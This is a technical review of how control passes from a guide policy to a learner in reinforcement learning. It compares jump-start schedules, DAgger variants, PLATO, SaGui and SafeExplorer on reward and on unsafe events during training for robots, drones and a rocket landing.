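In grasping, the learner improved faster early on with a gated h than with a random one, but it reached about the same final level with both. The random h should have done much worse if jump-starting works because the learner masters the end of the task before the beginning. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that the main benefit may come from the good states the guide reaches rather than from the order in which the learner meets them.

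The mazes are a partial exception. With fresh networks and 100,000 recorded steps, the two schedules scored about the same in the smallest mazes, but the gated schedule led by 31 points in the medium maze and by 19 in the large one. The standard deviation of 28.8 for random h in the medium maze means that some of those runs failed badly, while the gated runs all scored close to 87.

Order is one possible explanation for this lead, but the two schedules also differ in how training ends. A gated learner that passes every stage spends the rest of its training on whole episodes. A random schedule with ten possible values of h gives the learner a whole episode only one time in ten, even late in training. To separate the two effects, one could draw h at random for the first half of training and set it to zero for the second. If this schedule matched the gated one in the mazes, the order would matter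 little.

On the hand tasks, random h was sometimes clearly better, for example by 18 points on the door task with 10,000 recorded steps. A gate can keep a learner practising the last part of a task for a long time, which can't happen with a random schedule. This may have happened here, but the published scores don't include how far h had fallen by the end of each run. On the door task with the full dataset, the gated schedule's four-point lead is well within the noise.

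### The threshold and the number of stages

The gate's two settings are the number of recent evaluations it averages and the tolerance, which is how far this average may fall below the best earlier average. Uchendu and colleagues varied both in a large maze, with ten stages and five million training steps. Each score below comes from one training run.

| Tolerance | Latest evaluation only | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
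|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.7 | 56.7 | 74.8 |
| 5% | 51.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| 15% | 56.4 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

They conclude that a larger tolerance lowers the reward, because the learner moves on before it has mastered a stage. Runs with a 15% tolerance did score lowest, averaging 54, against 70 at each of the other tolerances. But at a tolerance of 0%, changing only the number of evaluations moved the score by 23 points in no consistent direction, which looks like chance. In the main experiments, gated runs on the same maze with the full dataset had a standard deviation of 9 or 17 points, depending on how the learner started. Nine single runs are too few to settle the matter. However, a similar test in grasping also gave slightly worse results at larger tolerances, and the number of evaluations had little effect.

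The researchers chose the number of stages by trial and error. They began with many small drops in h, made the drops larger until the learner got stuck at some stage, and kept the fewest stages that still worked. They tried only a few values and do not report scores for the rejected ones. The search also needs its own training runs, which the budget of a million steps does not include. In a simulator these runs take only computing time, but on a real robot each failed setting would mean more training with a learner that is stuck.

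### Landing a rocket with a falling ceiling on h

Jiang and colleagues applied jump-starting to a detailed simulation of a rocket landing. The rocket starts about 2 km up and as much as 500 m off to the side, falling at roughly 300 m/s. It has to touch down upright within 5 m of the target at no more than 1 m/s, in wind that the controller can't measure. The guide is a conventional controller that follows reference trajectories and succeeds in only 8% of landings.

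When h is long, such a weak guide has often ruined the landing before the learner takes over, but a short h leaves the learner almost the whole descent and little chance of finding a reward. Jiang and colleagues therefore drew h at random from a range between zero and a ceiling. They lowered the ceiling by 1/1,500 of its starting value after each training iteration in which the recent success rate was at least 30%. Reaching zero would therefore take at least 1,500 iterations, or about 30 million learner steps.

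They compared four methods over three training runs each. All of them used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that learns only from fresh episodes:

- PPO without a guide failed to learn the task.
- PPO with a reward for following the old controller's trajectories did poorly, because fixed trajectories adapt badly to wind and different starting points.
- PPO with random h and a fixed ceiling improved quickly at first but then levelled off.
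- PPO with random h and a falling ceiling improved just as quickly and went on to a high success rate.

The last two methods differ only in whether the ceiling falls, so their results are good evidence that a schedule should end with the learner controlling whole episodes. They also make the same explanation more plausible for the mazes.

The experiment doesn't test the other argument for random annealing, that a sudden drop in h disrupts learning. Jiang and colleagues left the staged schedule out of the comparison because they considered it incompatible with PPO, but a staged schedule with small drops might have worked.

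The paper's headline success rate of 97.39%, measured over a million simulated landings, comes from a second round of training. The policy from the first round became the guide for a new learner, which also had to move the engines more smoothly. The new learner improved faster than the first and ended with a higher success rate, despite the harder task. The rise from 8% to 97% therefore came from two handovers, the second with a far better guide.

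Most of the remaining failures were landings that broke one of the limits, usually the one on vertical speed. In about 0.5% of trials, the rocket did not land. In a few attempts, the learner steered too aggressively, and the rocket became unstable and came down far from the target. Jiang and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose adding safe reinforcement learning methods.

### Newer ways to move the takeover point

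Some recent variants can move the takeover point earlier or later. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, which trains language-model agents, one rule gives the learner 16 attempts at a task from the same point. If 12 or more attempts succeed, the learner takes over earlier, and if at most one succeeds, it takes over later. A learner that has advanced too far can therefore return to an easier stage, which the standard jump-start schedule does not allow.

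*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Salimans and Chen's method of starting from saved states. It draws each starting point from a window along a demonstration and moves the window according to the recent success rate. The size of each move is partly random to keep the schedule from getting stuck in a loop.

In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli and colleagues penalize the learner during training when its movement points in a different direction from the one their pretrained teacher model suggests, regardless of the movement's size. The penalty and the suggestions fade together, and both stop permanently once the improvement in reward passes a fixed threshold.

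Across nine versions of simulated manipulation tasks, fading guidance with a penalty on direction alone raised the average success rate at a fixed training budget from 34.2% for plain PPO to 78.1%. Guidance that faded in the same way but also penalized the size of the movement reached only 35.3%. On one pick-and-place task, however, penalizing size as well gave 86.7%, compared with 39.1% for direction alone, though the confidence intervals were very wide. Suggestions from teachers that succeeded only 10% of the time still helped. On a real arm, the trained policies succeeded in 70% of attempts at lifting a cube, 80% at pick-and-place and 20% at turning a peg upright.

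These results provide evidence about what kind of advice to give, but little about when to withdraw it. Moroncelli and colleagues used the same fading rule in both guided versions and did not compare either with a version that kept the directional penalty throughout training. They also did not test a jump-start in which the teacher takes control.

### Drops in performance during training

The jump-start benchmarks measure reward or success, not unsafe events. In the mazes, a learner scores for reaching the goal, regardless of how often the robot tipped over during training. The rocket study reports the failures of the finished policy but not the number of simulated crashes during training. Faster learning might reduce the total number of accidents, but an earlier handover might increase it, and these scores can't show which happened.

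Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, come closer by measuring how far performance falls while a pre-trained policy continues to learn. If the policy starts with a return of $p_0$ and then collects returns $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its degradation is

$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \ldots) - p_0}{p_0}$$

A policy that starts at 80 and once falls to 20 has a degradation of −0.75. The measure is strict because a single bad episode determines it, and longer runs are more likely to include one.

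Wang and colleagues pre-trained policies for three simulated movement tasks, then continued training with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that explores widely. In two of the tasks, performance fell almost to the level of random behaviour before recovering, even when the starting policy was good. They attribute this largely to states missing from the recordings. The learner may greatly overestimate the reward in such a state, so it goes there repeatedly until experience corrects the estimate. More cautious algorithms mostly avoided the drop but often learned slowly.

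A jump-start limits the damage because the learner first explores near the end of an episode, where a mistake has little time to grow. Wang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the drop, though the policy also improved less than with soft actor-critic alone. The schedule needed separate tuning for each task and each source of recorded data. They note that such tuning would be impractical for a hospital's heating system, because nobody could try out several schedules while patients were in the building.

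Wang and colleagues' own version, Automatic Jump-Start, doesn't need to be tuned for each task. At every step it uses a running estimate of performance to choose between the old policy and the learner, and it gives the learner more steps as the estimate improves. They report that it does about as well as a tuned jump-start. Like the standard jump-start gate, however, it responds to reward but not to harm.

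## Unsafe events when control passes on a fixed timetable

Withdrawing the guide slowly should make training safer, because the guide does more of the acting while the learner is still poor, but it also gives the learner less practice at acting alone. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) describe this conflict in *HG-DAgger*, a paper on learning to drive from human experts. In the extreme case, β stays at 1 and DAgger becomes plain behavioural cloning.

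Kelly and colleagues see no clear way to choose a good β in advance, and they doubt that every task has one. Finding one by trial and error on a real car is expensive, and any trial with too low a β is dangerous.

### Driving between stationary cars

In the experiments, the learner had to steer along a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 m, in either lane. All methods started with the same behavioural clone, trained on 10,000 human actions, and then collected about 2,000 labels in each of five more rounds. For DAgger, β was 0.85 in the first of these rounds and fell by 15% after each one. The human therefore still took 44% of the steps in the fifth round and 63% over all five.

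Human-gated DAgger has no mixing coefficient β. The learner drives until the human sees danger and takes the wheel. The human keeps control until the car is safe again, and new labels come only from these interventions.

In simulation, HG-DAgger's rates of collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than those of the other methods. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds. The researchers then trained and tested policies on a real car, with a safety driver on board and obstacles that existed only in software:

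| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that the clone and the DAgger policy each drove about a kilometre. A policy that collides once per kilometre on average still has a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without a collision, so the difference between one collision and none means little. Kelly and colleagues also warn that they have too little data from the car for statistical significance.

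These counts come from trained policies driving alone and exclude anything that happened during data collection, so they can't confirm that a higher β makes training safer. Kelly and colleagues also ran only one schedule for β, so the paper is more useful for describing the problem than for measuring it.

### What random switching does to a human's labels

A planning program gives the same label for a state whoever is in control, but a human driver steers partly by feeling how the car responds. When β = 0, the car carries out none of the human's commands. When β is between 0 and 1, it carries out some of them, which feels to the driver like a delay in the steering. People tend to respond by steering harder or changing their habits, and DAgger then trains the learner on these distorted actions.

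Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's overcorrections make an aircraft swing back and forth. They add that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

Control switches between the driver and the learner from one step to the next with probability 2β(1 − β), which works out to 26% in the first DAgger round and 49% in the fifth. Lowering β therefore nearly doubled the rate of switching, which is highest at β = 0.5. More frequent switching fits Kelly and colleagues' suggestion that poorer labels caused DAgger's erratic results in the later rounds, although they did not measure the quality of the labels.

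### A drone in a forest

An earlier project had trouble with human labels on a real machine. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used DAgger to teach a 420-gram quadcopter to avoid trees. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed and height, and the learner used images from a single camera to decide how fast to move left or right.

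A human pilot flew the first round (β = 1). In later rounds the learner flew (β = 0), while a computer recorded the pilot's joystick commands without carrying them out.

Since the pilots couldn't see the effect of their commands, they often turned too hard. Ross and colleagues noted that performance can drop quickly once the learner starts copying such turns. They therefore added a line to the video showing roughly where the current command would take the drone. They also let pilots label a recording at a third of normal speed, because it was hard to react in time to a drone that might suddenly turn towards a tree.

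The timetable gave the learner full control of the drone from round two, but the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing, and outdoors the drone flew on a light tether. Strictly applied, DAgger would have let the drone fly into trees while the pilot supplied labels. Because the pilot could intervene, the training data left out many of the states just before a crash. According to Ross and colleagues, DAgger's guarantee still holds if it is possible to learn a policy that stays within the states the pilot considers safe.

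Indoors, among artificial trees, the pilot had to intervene less often after each round and not at all after the third. Outdoors, the drone trained and flew in two places:

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Test flights | 800 m | 400 m |
| Learner's distance per failure after training | about 50 m | about 40 m |
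| Pilot's distance per failure | more than 220 m | about 80 m |

At these rates, the trained drone failed about once every 50 seconds in the park and once every 27 seconds in the forest, or roughly 16 times in the park tests and 10 times in the forest tests. Ross and colleagues report distances per failure rather than the total number of crashes during training, so the harm from withdrawing the pilot after one round is unclear.

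A different timetable would not have prevented many of these failures. About 29% of those in the park happened because the tree was outside the camera's view, often when the drone turned to avoid one tree and hit another beside it. Another 32% involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see. Excluding these two kinds of failure, the average distance rose to about 120 m in both places. More training did not always help. In the forest, the drone flew slightly worse after the second round of training than after the first, then improved.

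### Crashes under four timetables

In *PLATO*, Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016) counted crashes during training, which allows a more direct comparison of timetables. Their simulated quadcopter had to fly through a winding canyon at 6 m/s or between trees at 2 m/s. The expert was a planner that had access to the quadcopter's exact state and replanned at every step. The learner was a small neural network that received laser distances or a 5-by-20-pixel camera image, along with readings of the quadcopter's motion.

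The researchers trained ten DAgger policies with each of four timetables. In three of the timetables, β fell linearly from 1, reaching 0 in the last round, halfway through training or a quarter of the way through. In the fourth, the expert flew only in the first round.

In experiments by Kahn and colleagues, DAgger began to crash often when β dropped, though a carefully chosen timetable reduced the number of crashes. Some DAgger versions eventually flew about as long between crashes as policies trained with the researchers' own method, but they learned more slowly and crashed significantly more during training. Kahn and colleagues describe DAgger as quite sensitive to the schedule for β. In the Mario experiments, final scores barely differed between a fast decay and immediate withdrawal, but a final score may hide differences that would show up in a count of crashes.

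Another test moved the drone from the canyon to the forest halfway through training. Even with a carefully chosen timetable, DAgger crashed many times, because a learner trained only in the canyon couldn't fly between trees. At the move, β was 0.5 under the slowest timetable and 0 under the other three. A timetable that only lowers β can't give control back to the expert when conditions change. Kahn and colleagues expect the same problem in a real building if one floor's walls are a different colour from those where the drone trained.

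PLATO, their own method, avoids running the learner during training at all. At each step, the planner chooses its action by minimising

$$J_t(\pi) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

where $J_t$ is the expected future cost and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the planner's choice of action departs from the learner's. With λ = 0, the planner ignores the learner, and the data are the same as for behavioural cloning. As λ becomes very large, the planner does whatever the learner would do, as in DAgger with immediate withdrawal. In between, it flies in the learner's style where this costs little and departs from it to avoid a tree. The labels always come from the planner without the extra term.

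PLATO averaged less than one crash per two-minute round of flying, about the same as the planner alone. It also crashed rarely after the move from canyon to forest. Its final policies were at least as good as DAgger's.

Kahn and colleagues prove a bound for PLATO that grows linearly with the task horizon T, as DAgger's does, but only if the difference between planner and learner shrinks in proportion to 1/T². For 150 steps, that is 1/22,500, ignoring constants, so the planner would have to copy the learner almost exactly, including its mistakes. In practice, the researchers raised λ from zero until the planner's own flying began to suffer. This protects the drone but doesn't guarantee that the proof's condition holds. PLATO also can't use a human pilot as the expert, because the expert must adapt its plans to the learner using a model of how the drone moves.

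### A guide trained only to be safe

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, compared a timetable with a switch that responds to costs, using the same kind of guide for both. Their method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), is meant for cases where a robot can practise in a laboratory or simulator before anyone knows what its real task will be.

The guide trains in this controlled setting, where accidents are acceptable. It receives costs for unsafe behaviour but no reward for any task. A guide that only avoided costs could stand still, so Yang and colleagues also reward it for the distance it moves at each step. It learns to roam without causing much harm, and can later help learners with different goals. A comparison guide trained to act as randomly as possible within the cost limit was also safe, but it covered less ground, and the learners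 it guided needed more training to perform well.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the controlled setting is also safe in the real task under three conditions. Both must offer the same actions, the real task must allow at least as much cost, and the guide must observe everything that affects future costs. For instance, their guide needs to see the obstacles but not the goal.

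The learner then trains on the real task with an algorithm that raises the penalty for costs when they exceed the limit. The learner also receives a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to choose. This bonus rises and falls with the penalty, so the learner imitates the guide less as it becomes safer. A separate rule determines whether the guide or the learner acts, and the researchers tested two such rules.

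The first rule is a timetable called linear decay. The guide's probability of acting starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each iteration. At first, a random draw chooses between guide and learner at every step. As training continues, more episodes use a single draw at the start instead, which gives the whole episode to either the guide or the learner. The probability that an episode uses a draw at every step falls together with the guide's probability of acting. When both have reached 0.5, the learner controls about a quarter of episodes from start to finish, the guide controls another quarter, and the two share the rest.

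The second rule, control switch, lets the learner start every episode. If the learner incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of that episode. Even at the start of training, the learner can therefore complete a whole episode if it incurs no cost.

Data collected by the guide can mislead the learner, because the guide chooses actions that the learner would rarely take. Yang and colleagues therefore weight each sample by the learner's probability of choosing the action, divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. If the guide chose an action with probability 0.8 and the learner would have chosen it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.25, and the sample counts a quarter as much as one of the learner's own. Very large or very small weights can make training unstable, so the researchers limit them to between 0.1 and 2.0.

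### The timetable against the switch

The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. Each step with an unsafe interaction counts as one unsafe event, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The researchers ran training ten times on each task, with a different random seed each time.

| Task | Robot | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost limit |
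|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | point | one hazard | no objects | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | car | four hazards, four vases | goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | point | eight hazards, one vase | goal and all obstacles | 25 |

With the switch, average costs stayed within the limit throughout training in all three tasks, but with linear decay they exceeded it in the semi-dynamic and dynamic tasks. The learners trained with linear decay also performed worse in those two tasks when they acted alone.

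The limit applies to the average cost, so single episodes can exceed it even when a method counts as safe. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) wrote more cautiously in an earlier workshop paper, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, that the method "almost completely prevents" violations.

Two standard safe-learning algorithms broke the safety limits early in training when they learned from scratch. Pre-training them to move around safely made them little or no safer, even though they could observe more of the task than SaGui's guide could. Yang and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained policies had trouble adapting to a new reward.

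To test whether both the guide and the learner need to act, the researchers ran two more versions of the static task. When only the guide collected data, training was safe, but the learner did not become a safe, high-performing policy. When only the learner collected data, it eventually did about as well as with the switch, but it broke the cost limit early in training. In this one simple task, the guide's actions mainly kept training safe, and the learner had to act for itself to reach a good final result.

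They also varied the imitation bonus on the static task. Keeping it constant or reducing it on a timetable did not make training less safe, but the learner took longer to perform well than when the bonus depended on how safely it behaved. In the harder tasks, however, handing over control on a timetable led to violations.

### Why the timetable broke the limit

Under linear decay, the learner gains control at the same rate whether or not it has learned to avoid costs. To see how this can break a limit, let x be the share of episodes that the learner controls from start to finish, with the guide controlling the rest. The average cost is within the limit if

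$$(1-x)\,c_{\text{guide}} + x\,c_{\text{learner}} \le \text{limit}$$

Suppose the limit is 8, the guide's episodes cost 2 on average and the untrained learner's cost 60. The learner can then control only about 10% of episodes. By the time the timetable gives it a third of them, its average cost must have fallen to 20, and by the time it has half, to 14. If it learns more slowly than that, the average breaks the limit. A harder task probably means slower learning, which would explain why linear decay failed in the two harder tasks. (The calculation is only approximate when guide and learner alternate within an episode, because either one can correct or worsen the other's situation.)

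With the switch, the learner can add only one unit of cost per episode before the guide takes over. If the guide then adds 2 on average, the total averages 3, however bad the learner is. The guide must be able to cope with the situations in which it takes over, so Yang and colleagues trained theirs to keep expected costs within the limit even from a state where a cost had just occurred. As the learner improves, it goes longer without a cost, so it automatically stays in control for longer.

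### Two different diets of data

The comparison is weakened because the learner also trains on different data under the two rules. With linear decay, most of the early data come from the guide. With the switch, the learner begins every episode. The algorithm then stores the learner's data separately from the guide's and draws 75% of each training batch from the learner's steps. Yang and colleagues name the number of samples from the guide as the key difference between the rules, and they attribute the poor final performance under linear decay to a lack of early data from the learner.

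The shortage of data may also have caused some of the violations. A learner with little experience of its own actions would still be unsafe when the timetable gave it control. A test could record how much the guide acts at each stage of training under the switch, then run a timetable that gives the guide the same share of actions at each stage but at random moments. Both versions would draw the same proportion of each batch from the learner's data. If the run with the timetable still broke the limit, the timing of the guide's actions would be responsible.

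The switch has a different limitation because it acts only after a cost has occurred. In Safety Gym, touching a vase incurs a cost of 1 and the episode continues. But if the first cost comes from a drone hitting a tree, the drone may be too damaged for the guide to control. The total cost for the episode would still look low because the crash would count as a single event. In such tasks, the guide has to take over before the first cost. Yang and colleagues leave this to future work on combining the switch with recovery methods.

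Yang and colleagues also tested an existing method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization, using an expert already trained on the real task and the same rule that the expert takes over after a cost. Training stayed within the limits throughout, but the learner was unsafe when it acted alone. They attribute SaGui's better result to its imitation bonus.

### A guide horizon under a cost limit

A guide horizon raises a further difficulty. The learner always acts last, so in a plain jump-start the guide cannot step in after the learner's first mistake. *Guided Online Distillation* (2023) applies a jump-start guide under cost constraints, and *SAMG* (2024) cites that paper in its work on moving from recorded data to live training.

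In the example with a limit of 8, suppose costs build up evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps. The untrained learner could then control only about the last 100 steps. Whether it could safely take over earlier would depend on how quickly its costs fell, and a fixed timetable for h, like one for β, is not adjusted for this.

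## Unsafe events when control depends on the learner's state or measured safety

SaGui switches only after a cost occurs, which is too late for a walking robot if the first cost is a fall. SafeExplorer (Daneshmand et al.) switches earlier, when the robot has left its upright posture but may still be able to recover.

### A safe region that grows

The safe region contains every state within a radius d of normal standing. The distance combines the height of the robot's body with its tilt. The learner acts inside the region and a recovery policy acts outside it.

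The recovery policy is the guide here, but it has no information about the task. Daneshmand and colleagues trained it beforehand to stabilise the robot from awkward starting positions and kept it fixed while the learner trained.

The radius grows linearly over the N updates of training. At update u it is

$$d(u) = d_0 + \frac{u-1}{N}\,d_{\max}$$

The starting radius $d_0$ is close to zero, so at first the slightest wobble triggers the recovery policy. Although the state determines which policy acts, the radius grows on a schedule, so the learner later has to handle larger wobbles itself.

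How far the radius grows determines whether the guide ever stops acting. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, normally stands at a height of 0.75 m and counts as fallen when its body drops below 0.3 m. Tilt adds very little to its distance, so it falls at a distance of about 0.45. In the main experiments the radius ends at 0.41, so the recovery policy can still act just before a fall. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the final region contains every state short of a fall, so the recovery policy can no longer act. The published distances imply that this happens with about 18% of training left.

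### Why data from two policies mislead the learner

SafeExplorer builds on PPO, a policy-gradient method. Such methods raise the probability of actions that led to a high return and lower the probability of actions that led to a low return. These updates assume that the learner chose the actions.

Suppose that in some state the learner steps left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and that both steps lead to a return of 1, so neither action is better. The basic method changes the probability of the chosen action in proportion to the return divided by that probability. Each step right therefore raises the probability of stepping right in proportion to 1/0.1 = 10, and each step left lowers it in proportion to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1. These changes cancel on average because the larger ones are rarer.

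If the recovery policy now acts in this state and always steps right, every visit pushes the learner towards the right by 10, and nothing pushes it back. (PPO first subtracts an estimate of the expected return, which would remove the push in this example but not in general.) The correct push is zero whatever the returns are, because the recovery policy will act in this state however the learner changes, so the learner's preferences there cannot affect the return.

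Importance weights, which SaGui uses, are the usual way to correct for data collected by another policy. In the example, the weight is the learner's probability of stepping right divided by the recovery policy's, or 0.1/1. This weight reduces the push from 10 to 1. The push doesn't fall to zero because the recovery policy never takes the steps to the left that would balance it.

With continuous actions, such as joint positions, the weight is undefined if the recovery policy is deterministic. The learner has a probability density over a range of values, but the recovery policy always picks one exact value, so it has no density to divide by. Capping the weights therefore doesn't help.

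Daneshmand and colleagues also let the recovery policy choose its actions partly at random, so that the weights were defined. The weighted gradient was up to about ten trillion times as variable as a gradient that left out the recovery steps, because the learner would almost never have chosen the recovery policy's actions. Training with capped weights lowered the final reward by 40% on Ant and by 7% on Go1, a simulated commercial four-legged robot. It made no clear difference on HalfCheetah.

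### Counting only the learner's own steps

Theorem 1 of Daneshmand and colleagues gives the correct gradient. Let θ stand for the learner's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the learner, μ for the guide and P for the environment. The probability of an episode τ is a product of separate factors:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t:\,\text{learner acts}}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t:\,\text{guide acts}}\mu(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

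Only the learner's factors depend on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating removes every term without θ. If r(τ) is the return of the episode and $V_{\text{pair}}$ is the expected return when learner and guide act together, then

$$\nabla_\theta V_{\text{pair}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t:\,\text{learner acts}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

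This is called a masked gradient because it masks out the guide's steps, but the return r(τ) still reflects what happened during those steps. If the learner leaves the region and the recovery policy fails to return it, the lost reward counts against the learner's earlier actions. Successful recoveries also earn no reward during training, so the learner gains nothing from time spent in recovery.

The formula never uses the guide's probabilities, so the guide can be deterministic. It does require a fixed guide and a rule that chooses who acts from the state alone. Jump-start reinforcement learning satisfies both conditions if the state includes the step number. The sum then runs over the steps after the guide horizon:

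$$\nabla_\theta V_{\text{pair}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t=h+1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

The theorem would also cover a random draw with mixing coefficient β if the state included the result of the draw. But it excludes rules that use the learner's proposed action to decide who acts, because changing the learner would then also change how often the guide takes over. The rule of Yu and colleagues appears to be excluded because it compares the estimated costs of the guide's action and the learner's.

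### The return of the pair and of the learner alone

The masked gradient improves the return of learner and guide together. If the guide is going to leave, what matters is $V_{\text{learner}}$, the expected return of the learner alone. Theorem 4 limits the difference:

$$\left|V_{\text{learner}} - V_{\text{pair}}\right| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The last term, $p_{\text{out}}$, is the discounted share of time the learner would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone.

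The proof uses the same Kakade and Langford identity as the jump-start theorem. The identity expresses the difference between the two returns as a sum over the states the learner visits when it acts alone. Inside the region, the learner acts in both cases, so those states contribute nothing. Outside it, one different action can change the discounted return by at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Summing over all steps gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

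For a given learner, a larger region leaves fewer states outside, so $p_{\text{out}}$ falls and the bound tightens. If the region covers every state the robot can reach, the two returns are equal. But the bound is loose. With $r_{\max} = 10$ and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of $p_{\text{out}}$ is 200,000, while two discounted returns can differ by at most 2,000, so the bound is informative only if the learner alone would spend less than 1% of its time outside.

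Daneshmand and colleagues measured the difference directly by regularly running the learner without the recovery policy. These are the averages over the last fifth of training, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Robot | Steps under the recovery policy | Pair's return minus learner's | Falls per episode, learner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 0 ± 16 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 0% | −6 ± 30 | 0.12 |
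| Go1 | 4.8% | 584 ± 222 | 0.39 |

Without its guide, the learner loses about 11% of the return on Go1 and falls in about two out of five episodes. On Ant, the returns with and without the guide are nearly equal, but the learner still falls in about one in eight episodes. A small gap between the returns means that the guide no longer makes much difference, but the learner can still be unsafe. If the region covered everything from the first update, the gap would be zero throughout, even though the untrained learner would fall constantly.

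### Falls during training

The main experiments ran for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1, with ten random seeds each. The table gives the total number of falls during training, including those for standard PPO, which has no guide.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,899 ± 1,573 | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 17,458 ± 1,950 |
| SafeExplorer | 15.3 ± 14.7 | 866 ± 718 | 830 ± 216 |
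| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction, counting the recovery policy's own training | 21 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's final reward. The difference was largest on Ant, where SafeExplorer scored 2,698 ± 237 and PPO scored 259 ± 100.

The last row matters for anyone who doesn't already have a recovery policy. Ant's recovery policy fell 17,723 times while learning to stand, about twenty times as often as the learner it later protected. Those falls can happen in a simulator or a padded rig, and several learners can share one recovery policy. If 40 training runs shared it, falls on Ant would drop by a factor of 29. The factor of 255 is rough, since a separate batch of ten HalfCheetah runs with the same settings averaged 33 falls instead of 15.

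All of these falls happened in simulation. Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim the method is ready for real robots. Running 8 million steps on a physical HalfCheetah or Ant would take about 111 hours.

*Constrained policy optimisation*, an algorithm that acts without a guide and tries to keep the rate of falls below a limit, fell 17 times on HalfCheetah and 838 times on Ant, about as rarely as SafeExplorer. However, its reward on Ant was less than half of SafeExplorer's, and on Go1 it fell 37,364 times, more than twice as often as standard PPO.

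### The same schedule with different uses of the data

Daneshmand and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to use the same growing region and recovery policy, so that only the treatment of the recovery steps differed. One of them, adapted from Recovery RL, records the learner's proposed action at those steps as if the learner had carried it out. On Ant, the agent fell 51,987 times with this method and 55,202 times with the other. Both counts are higher than PPO's without a guide and about sixty times SafeExplorer's. A state-triggered switch with a gradually growing region was therefore not enough by itself to reduce falls.

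The tests of SafeExplorer's components don't support crediting the masked gradient. The method has two other parts. It uses the outcome of each recovery, instead of a learned estimate, to calculate the value of the state where the recovery policy took over. It also trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time.

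| Version | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 165 | 4,505 | 2,844 | 1,364 |
| Mask only | 306 | 50,011 | 972 | 222 |
| Mask and calculated values | 73 | 35,481 | 926 | 174 |
| Full SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

(The two middle rows are averages over five runs, the others over ten.)

With the mask alone, falls dropped on Go1 but rose on the other two robots, elevenfold on Ant. The version without a mask also earned more reward than full SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Go1. Removing the bias makes the update correct for the pair's return, but it also discards anything the learner might have learned from the recovery steps, which made up 28% of all steps on Ant. The learner then gets no practice at regaining its balance until the region grows and it suddenly needs to recover.

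Copying successful recoveries fills this gap, much as the expert's labels do in DAgger. On Ant, the learner succeeded only when it copied them. Excluding failed recoveries matters because Ant's recovery policy is weak, and about 9% of its interventions still end in a fall. Weighting each recovery by how much it improved the robot's situation, instead of requiring success, led to 11,745 falls.

### The shape of the schedule

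Daneshmand and colleagues also compared four ways of growing the region for Ant, again with ten runs each. The numbers differ from those above because the maximum radius was 0.56 instead of 0.4.

| Growth of the region | Training falls | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,058 ± 934 | 2,938 ± 268 |
| Logarithmic | 1,120 ± 752 | 3,055 ± 346 |
| Four abrupt steps | 5,796 ± 2,282 | 1,601 ± 464 |
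| Full size from the start | 30,305 ± 6,863 | 305 ± 85 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that the shape of a schedule can affect safety. Growing the region in four abrupt steps caused more than five times as many falls as growing it smoothly, and also produced a worse final learner.

The logarithmic schedule widens the region quickly at first and slowly later, so the learner must handle large deviations earlier than under the linear schedule, yet falls hardly changed. This suggests that the sudden jumps, rather than early responsibility in general, caused the extra falls. After a jump, the learner controls a band of states in which it has never acted. Jiang and colleagues gave the same reason for lowering the guide horizon gradually, but they did not test a staged schedule.

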